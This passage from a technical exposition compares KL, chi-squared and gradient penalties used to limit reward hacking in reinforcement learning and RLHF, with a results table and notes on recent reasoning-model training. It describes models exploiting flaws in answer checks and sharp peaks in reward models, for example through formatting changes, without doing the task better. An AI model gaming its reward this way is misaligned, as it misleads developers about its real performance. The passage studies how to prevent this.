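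Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over what the reference policy does, and let σ be the standard deviation of each. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Whenever the bracket is positive, the true reward has improved. The formula also gives a weight, $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, for a penalty on the square root of χ². This weight is $0.44\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ if the correlation $r$ is 0.9, and $0.87\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ if it is 0.5. Here λ literally represents a belief about how far the proxy might be wrong, which is how Turner and colleagues loosely described λ in AUP. The developer still has to estimate $r$ without seeing the true reward.

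They compared penalties in five settings, choosing the λ that gave the highest true reward for each. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
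| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The usual penalty prevented disaster in the glucose test but did not improve on the reference policy. In the language-model test, the ordinary KL penalty did nearly as well as the χ² penalty. A chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt visits no later states, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing states and actions together.

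Penalties on actions and penalties on states differ once a language model works through many steps with tools, as Laidlaw and colleagues expected. A penalty on states could then cover the deleted backup folder, if the state description recorded it. But the penalty would still depend on how often the reference policy deletes folders, and it would not be larger because this folder can't be restored.

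### Whether reasoning models still need a KL term

Much recent training bases rewards on checks that a program can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. *DAPO* (2025) removed the KL term from such training. It argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and that checking the answer directly avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the KL term for rule-based rewards.

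Removing the KL penalty has had mixed results in experiments. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model's average accuracy on mathematical tests was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found that a model working with images and text reasoned better without the penalty but did worse on general tests, apparently because it lost other knowledge. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a KL weight of only 0.0001 prevented this.

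In these studies, the KL penalty mainly protects the model's existing abilities or keeps training stable, which is different from protecting against a faulty reward. A program that checks answers can also give faulty rewards. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reviews cases in which models exploited flaws in the check without doing the task better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as typical for learned reward models.

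Evidence on whether the KL penalty improves the true reward is also mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that staying closer to the reference policy during initial training on fixed data can worsen reward hacking during later reinforcement learning.

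*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in reasoning training but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, because the penalty otherwise grows until learning almost stops. Earlier changes then count as normal behaviour, as they do when a baseline restarts in a gridworld. If each round of training reaches its best policy, k rounds with weight λ give the same result as one round with weight λ/k. In the medicine example with the mean score and λ = 10, the leaflet is the most likely answer after one round, at 53%. After one reset and a second round, the confident dose is the most likely, at 52%.

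Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets can nevertheless improve results. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the score, where a small change such as different formatting earns a much higher reward. Resets led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. They then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which directly favours flat regions. This did better than a KL penalty whether the rewards came from a learned model, rules or a language model acting as judge. Their argument covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks, so it gives no reason to expect protection against a reward model that consistently overrates a whole style of answer.
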